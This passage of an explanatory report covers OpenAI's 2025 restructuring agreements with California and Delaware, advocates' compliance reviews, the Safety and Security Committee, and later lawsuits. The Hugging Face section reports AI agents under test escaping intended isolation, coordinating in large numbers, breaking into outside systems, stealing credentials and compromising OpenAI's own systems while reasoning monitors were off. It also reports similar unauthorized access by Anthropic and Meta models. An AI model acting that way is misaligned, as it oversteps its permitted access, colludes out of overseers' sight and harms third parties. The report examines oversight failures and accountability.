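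The nonprofit's grantmaking has sped up. It gave about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes. Ifeng reported in December 2026 that the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million, which puts it ahead of its March target. At that rate, it would take almost 17 years to commit $25 billion. The comparison with private foundations is somewhat harsh, since nearly all of the nonprofit's wealth is in shares of a company that is not yet publicly traded. The comparison is fairer as a criticism of the nonprofit's priorities, because OpenAI expects AGI soon.

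### Good or bad compared with what?

Whitmer's verdict on the deal depended on what he compared it with. He had no doubt that it was better than the December 2024 plan. He was less sure that it was better than the way OpenAI had actually been operating, but he thought there was a reasonable argument that it was. He called it "just a bad deal" and "in some sense a catastrophe" compared with what OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015.

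He was wary of comparing the outcome with OpenAI's opening offer, because an extreme opening offer can make any compromise look like a victory. He wondered whether OpenAI had made one deliberately, though he did not claim to know. He also understood why the attorneys general had settled for less than he wanted. They were elected officials negotiating with an extremely valuable company, and the press had reported that OpenAI might leave California if it did not get a deal.

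The comparison with the old status quo is the most disputed. One of Wiblin's listeners argued that the nonprofit's complete control had been "illusory in practice", because OpenAI had behaved like an ordinary technology company for years. The listener added that the nonprofit might take a narrower power more seriously, especially with two attorneys general watching. Events in November 2023 support the claim about the past. The nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive but reinstated him after nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him. Whitmer said the argument was "not a crazy reaction" and noted that a year earlier it had been unclear whether the attorneys general were supervising OpenAI as a charity at all.

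OpenAI's defense was that investors would not keep funding it under the old structure. Wiblin extended this argument for the deal. If the Safety and Security Committee made OpenAI more responsible than its rivals, it would be good for OpenAI to stay at the frontier, and few investors would put in hundreds of billions of dollars if a charity were going to take control of AGI. He was not persuaded, because he thought Anthropic, and probably Google, had been more responsible. Whitmer replied that OpenAI had not seemed to struggle to attract money or staff, but admitted that he lacked the information to be sure. SoftBank's right to take back $10 billion counts against his reply, because it shows that a major investor cared about the structure, though not that SoftBank would have left.

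Others judged the deal more harshly. The consumer group Public Citizen had already opposed giving the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. After the deal, Public Citizen's Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's remaining control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. He and Wiblin's listener agreed about the past but disagreed about whether new rules could make the same board behave differently.

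The coalition shared some of Weissman's pessimism. It wrote that the restructuring "plainly does not advance" OpenAI's mission. Whitmer personally would have preferred the attorneys general to hold OpenAI to its original purpose, though he conceded that this purpose may have been naive. But the coalition thought the new powers were real enough to be worth enforcing.

### Who changed OpenAI's plan?

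LASST has told potential donors that its work "helped convince OpenAI to back off its original restructuring proposal". The dates are consistent with this. The coalition sent its first letter on 17 April 2025, and OpenAI announced 18 days later that the nonprofit would stay in control. In its letter to Bonta that May, OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit's board had decided after "consultation with civic leaders" and discussions with both attorneys general. It did not name the leaders, and it may have meant the advisory commission it had set up or the California groups that had petitioned Bonta on 9 April.

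But the attorneys general had begun their inquiries before the coalition existed. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, 11 weeks before LASST and Encode went to court and six months before the April letter. In October 2025 Bonta said his office had been investigating for a year and a half. Both offices credited their own negotiations, and the Delaware Department of Justice attributed the May reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. They had an interest in taking credit, as LASST did. However, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged changing the plan in discussions with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). Musk's lawsuit added pressure, since it could have led a court to block the restructuring.

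Whitmer recalled that one of the agreements used the word "primacy", which he said was not a standard term but had appeared in the coalition's advocacy. The word is not in California's memorandum, but it appears three times in the Delaware announcement, once in a description of what Jennings had wanted since her review began. Her office might have borrowed it from the coalition, though a lawyer could easily have chosen it independently.

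The final terms are better evidence of influence. In its May letter, the coalition listed six safeguards that OpenAI's revised plan did not clearly preserve. The October conditions included a majority-independent board and a weaker version of the Charter safeguard, which required only that the Charter be published. For safety decisions only, they also restored the priority of the mission over profit and a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce. The other two safeguards, the profit caps and the nonprofit's claim on AGI, were gone. So the attorneys general went beyond what OpenAI had offered in May, often in the direction the coalition had asked for. This makes it plausible that the coalition had some influence, particularly on the details, though Jennings's staff and outside lawyers could have identified the same gaps.

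Whitmer described the coalition's role fairly modestly. The attorneys general could demand OpenAI's documents and the coalition could not, so its members saw themselves as "adjunct helpers" who provided research and explained the AI context. They urged officials to take seriously that OpenAI was founded to prepare for AGI, even if the officials doubted that AGI was coming. Whitmer also believed that public support had made it easier for the two offices to stand up to a wealthy opponent.

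It felt to him like "a big impact", but he said the counterfactual was hard to work out and doubted anyone would ever really know how much any of this had mattered. He gave the attorneys general and their staff a lot of the credit. The coalition's November statement also thanked them, along with OpenAI's former employees and EyesOnOpenAI, another coalition that had campaigned against the plan.

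## Has the arrangement worked in its first year?

In November 2025 Not For Private Gain listed five signs that OpenAI was using its new structure to advance the mission:

- Directors on both boards would take their two sets of duties seriously, and would act if they found they could not keep them apart.
- The nonprofit would appoint a new, independent director with relevant expertise, because OpenAI had not chosen the existing ones for the narrower job of overseeing safety.
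- It would appoint a chief executive independent of the PBC, which ruled out Altman.
- It would give the SSC full-time staff and outside experts.
- OpenAI would tell the public more, starting with the warrant's terms, the 2024 consent that defines the SSC's powers, and its plans for honoring the stop-and-assist commitment.

Only the board appointment has clearly happened. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026. The nonprofit still had no chief executive when the coalition checked that month, and outsiders had seen no sign of staff for the Safety and Security Committee.

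### The September 2026 review

The coalition's second assessment came from LASST and Encode alone. Whitmer, Dong and Ben Rashkovich signed it for LASST, and Calvin and Brian McGrail for Encode. They compared 20 commitments with the public record, which consisted mainly of OpenAI's own announcements, press reports and testimony from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain gave these ratings:

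| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; Class N powers; unchanged mission; published Charter; SSC's power to require safeguards |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Nonprofit directors' duties; charitable assets in California; nonprofit's approval of major changes; SSC's approval right; SSC chair's access to PBC meetings; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; training |
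| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule; resources for the nonprofit; independent majority on the PBC's board |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | Second nonprofit-only director; annual public report |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that nobody outside OpenAI had seen a breach. The SSC's approval right got this rating even though OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract behind that right, including whether the contract was still in force. The partial rating was given because OpenAI had introduced parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but Florida's attorney general and others had sued, alleging that the company's protections were inadequate.

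### Has the committee used its power?

The best evidence in OpenAI's favor comes from Kolter, the SSC's chair, who testified at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for information before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back.

The delays Kolter described answer the fear that the SSC would never use its authority, but it is hard to tell how much they mattered. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Some of the delays may also predate October 2025, since the SSC already existed then, and those would be weak evidence about the new rules. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it never asked for anything burdensome. Kolter was also describing his own committee's record, though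 under oath.

The jury rejected Musk's case because he had waited too long to sue, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported. The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack. They copied private code and stole credentials. Agents also compromised OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI did not realize its models were responsible until after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI later called the incident a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI.

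OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. A team noticed in May that agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The company has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

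LASST and Encode concluded that the break-in was probably foreseeable and avoidable, and the dates support that conclusion. They went further by rating the mission-only rule as potentially breached. To prove a breach, Bonta would need evidence that the PBC's directors dealt with the matter and considered shareholders' financial interests. The public record shows employees making the decisions, and misjudging a risk does not by itself show that someone considered anything other than the mission.

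No one outside OpenAI knows what the SSC did. LASST and Encode said that they could not tell whether it had played any role or had heard about the earlier failures. If managers never told the committee about them, the important decisions never reached it, and its approval right was of little use. If the committee knew and let the tests resume, it made a bad judgment. The first case would call for a duty to report incidents, while more staff might help in the second. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee the company's investigation.

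Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing, so OpenAI's structure can't be the whole explanation. LASST and Encode thought OpenAI's case was arguably the most serious. The other two incidents began with an outside vendor's configuration errors, and neither involved as many agents working together.

### A safety policy that fell behind

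OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to review the document at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated it since April 2025. The framework did not reflect OpenAI's division into a nonprofit and a PBC, or the SSC's agreed power to halt a release. It also contained no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the highest risk level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level.

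In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical cyber capabilities. The policy still lacked the safeguards for this, so OpenAI had to improvise them. It paused many of Astra's training and testing jobs until they met a stricter security standard, and promised to update the policy and slow its training in the meantime. LASST and Encode gave OpenAI credit for these steps, but objected that it was revising the policy in response to a serious incident, when the policy was supposed to prevent one.

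They were also suspicious of a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with European rules. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own policy can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The new policy omits the older one's promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. It also applies mostly to models OpenAI has released, and the Hugging Face agents were running in internal tests.

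LASST and Encode took these omissions as a reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to the promises it left out. A more ordinary explanation is that companies seldom promise more than the law requires when they can be fined for falling short. The attorneys general did not require OpenAI to keep the Preparedness Framework up to date, so OpenAI did not breach the agreements by letting it age, though its age is evidence about OpenAI's priorities.

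### Who works for the nonprofit?

The second potential breach concerns the resources the PBC must give the nonprofit. LASST and Encode found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. They also cited testimony at the Musk trial from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

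That description is strange for a body whose committee can halt a release. But Taylor was answering a question about research, and LASST and Encode accept that the nonprofit does not need to do research itself. The SSC may also be getting unannounced help from PBC employees.

Even if the SSC has no help, the PBC may not have broken its promise to provide resources. If the nonprofit's board never asked for oversight staff, the nonprofit's directors, who owe a duty to the mission, would be responsible for the failure. The attorneys general could still pursue it, but they would be enforcing the directors' duty, not the PBC's promise.

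### How many directors are independent?

Whether the third potential breach occurred depends almost entirely on how independence is defined. Of the PBC's nine directors, only Altman worked for the company, so eight were independent by the narrowest test. LASST and Encode counted six directors, including Altman, with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, leaving three independent. Two of the six, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, both of which are OpenAI customers.

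The PBC's own board decides which directors are independent, so LASST and Encode could show that the ties exist but not that the board broke the rule. They asked OpenAI to name the directors it considers independent and state the standard it applies.

Some financial ties have become public since the deal. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares. D'Angelo's stake matters more than Altman's because nobody counts Altman as independent and D'Angelo sits on the SSC.

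In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to investigate the contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. Teri Olle, whose organization belongs to the coalition, said in an Economic Security Project press release that Bonta needed to "step in and revisit his agreement with OpenAI". Paragraph 22 may give him a way to do so, because it made his decision not to object conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts. But someone would have to show that OpenAI already knew about the contract in October 2025 and concealed it.

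### Does Christiano count?

LASST and Encode's list of directors does not include Christiano, so his appointment made their "to be determined" rating outdated almost immediately. He joined about seven weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that this met the requirement, but calls it the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI made the appointment for publicity after the Hugging Face break-in.

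The wording leaves some doubt about whether Christiano counts. Under paragraph 14 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, "at least one current NFP director", besides the SSC's chair, will serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. Christiano was not a director when Bonta and OpenAI signed the memorandum. Read literally, the paragraph required someone already on the nonprofit's board to give up a seat on the PBC's, and none of the remaining directors had done so by October 2026. "Current" could also mean current at the deadline, which would include Christiano.

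The Delaware Department of Justice left out the word "current" when it summarized its own condition. It wrote that the nonprofit's board "will have at least two directors", counting the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board. Christiano satisfies that. The coalition also left out "current" when it paraphrased the two agreements, and it had originally asked for a new director. A newcomer arguably serves the purpose better than a director who has spent a year on the PBC's board. Under the literal reading, however, a director would have had to leave the PBC's board, and OpenAI avoided that by enlarging the nonprofit's board. The directors who serve on both boards can still outvote Kolter and Christiano on anything.

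### The annual report

As of early December 2026, the PBC does not appear to have published its first annual report on the mission. Paragraph 17 of the memorandum sets no exact date for it. The most natural deadline was 28 October, a year after the recapitalization, although OpenAI could argue that a report on a full year has to come out after the year ends.

LASST and Encode had hoped that the report would answer eight questions:

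1. What does OpenAI treat as a "safety and security" decision?
2. When has the SSC used its authority, and did it review the decisions before the break-in or OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon?
3. What money, staff and access to technology does the SSC have?
4. How did it learn about safety incidents, and what did it do?
5. How do directors manage their dual loyalties, and does the nonprofit's board have its own lawyer?
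6. How would OpenAI carry out the stop-and-assist commitment?
7. Will the nonprofit's powers survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI expects in 2027 or sooner?
8. How does the PBC decide which directors are independent?

Kolter's testimony partly answers the second question. OpenAI could answer much of the first by publishing a few lines of the contract that gives the SSC its approval right. Bonta's office should already have that contract, so he may know much more than LASST does about whether the arrangement is working.

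### Harsher verdicts

*OpenAI Report Card* concluded that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, and that the first year had proved this. Some of its evidence is weak. It reports that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams, but over a period of roughly two years that began before the agreements. It also accuses OpenAI of dropping references to safety from the nonprofit's mission, but LASST and Encode found no public change to the mission since the restructuring and rated OpenAI compliant on that point. Paragraph 3 protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so a change of wording elsewhere would not breach that paragraph.

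In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group, the law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026) compared OpenAI with Google and Anthropic. She found that the three companies have quite different legal structures but all favor money when it conflicts with their mission. If she is right, better conditions on the recapitalization would have changed little. The delays Kolter described are a possible counterexample, but only if they cost OpenAI money.

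OpenAI claimed the opposite when it completed the recapitalization, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* that the deal kept "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

### California sues

The break-in tested the attorneys general as well as OpenAI. Fifteen states demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta had opened an investigation by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cited Politico. He sued the PBC and the nonprofit on 16 November.

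California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by testing dangerous models without the safeguards it had promised. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

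That is close to saying that OpenAI broke the mission-only rule, but Bonta relies on the unfair competition and nuisance laws. The complaint's introduction does not mention the memorandum, treats the nonprofit and the PBC together as "OpenAI", and makes no separate accusation against the SSC. Bonta had practical reasons to use those laws. They let him seek civil penalties, which the memorandum does not provide for, and he does not have to prove what directors were thinking. He also need not give up anything by using them, because paragraph 23 of the memorandum reserves each side's rights in other litigation.

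Bonta's allegation that OpenAI obstructed his investigation does bear on the memorandum. He says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. In paragraph 18, OpenAI promised to give his office "timely information about its operations" for their regular meetings. LASST and Encode had presumed in September that OpenAI was complying with that paragraph. A company could attend every meeting and still resist a subpoena, but proof of obstruction would cast doubt on their presumption.

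OpenAI had not yet commented when Johnson (2026) reported the filing in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. On the same day, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. This could provide some of the expert scrutiny that LASST wanted for the SSC. But the program is OpenAI's own pilot, and none of the attorneys general's conditions requires OpenAI to continue it.

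### Whitmer's suit against five companies

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same San Francisco court under the unfair competition law. Whitmer is one of the lawyers for the nonprofits, which are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the Hugging Face break-in. It argues that the companies are building systems that they admit could be catastrophic and that they do not know how to control, and that "Defendants must be stopped."

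The nonprofit is also a defendant in this suit, but the complaint's introduction does not mention the restructuring agreements. It makes no exception for a company whose nonprofit can halt a release, and the same argument applies to Google and Meta, which have no such nonprofit. The plaintiffs could therefore win or lose without the court deciding whether OpenAI kept its promises to the attorneys general. The suit changes LASST's position, since its founder is now opposing OpenAI in court while LASST assesses the company's compliance. LASST's September review came out about two months before he filed the suit.
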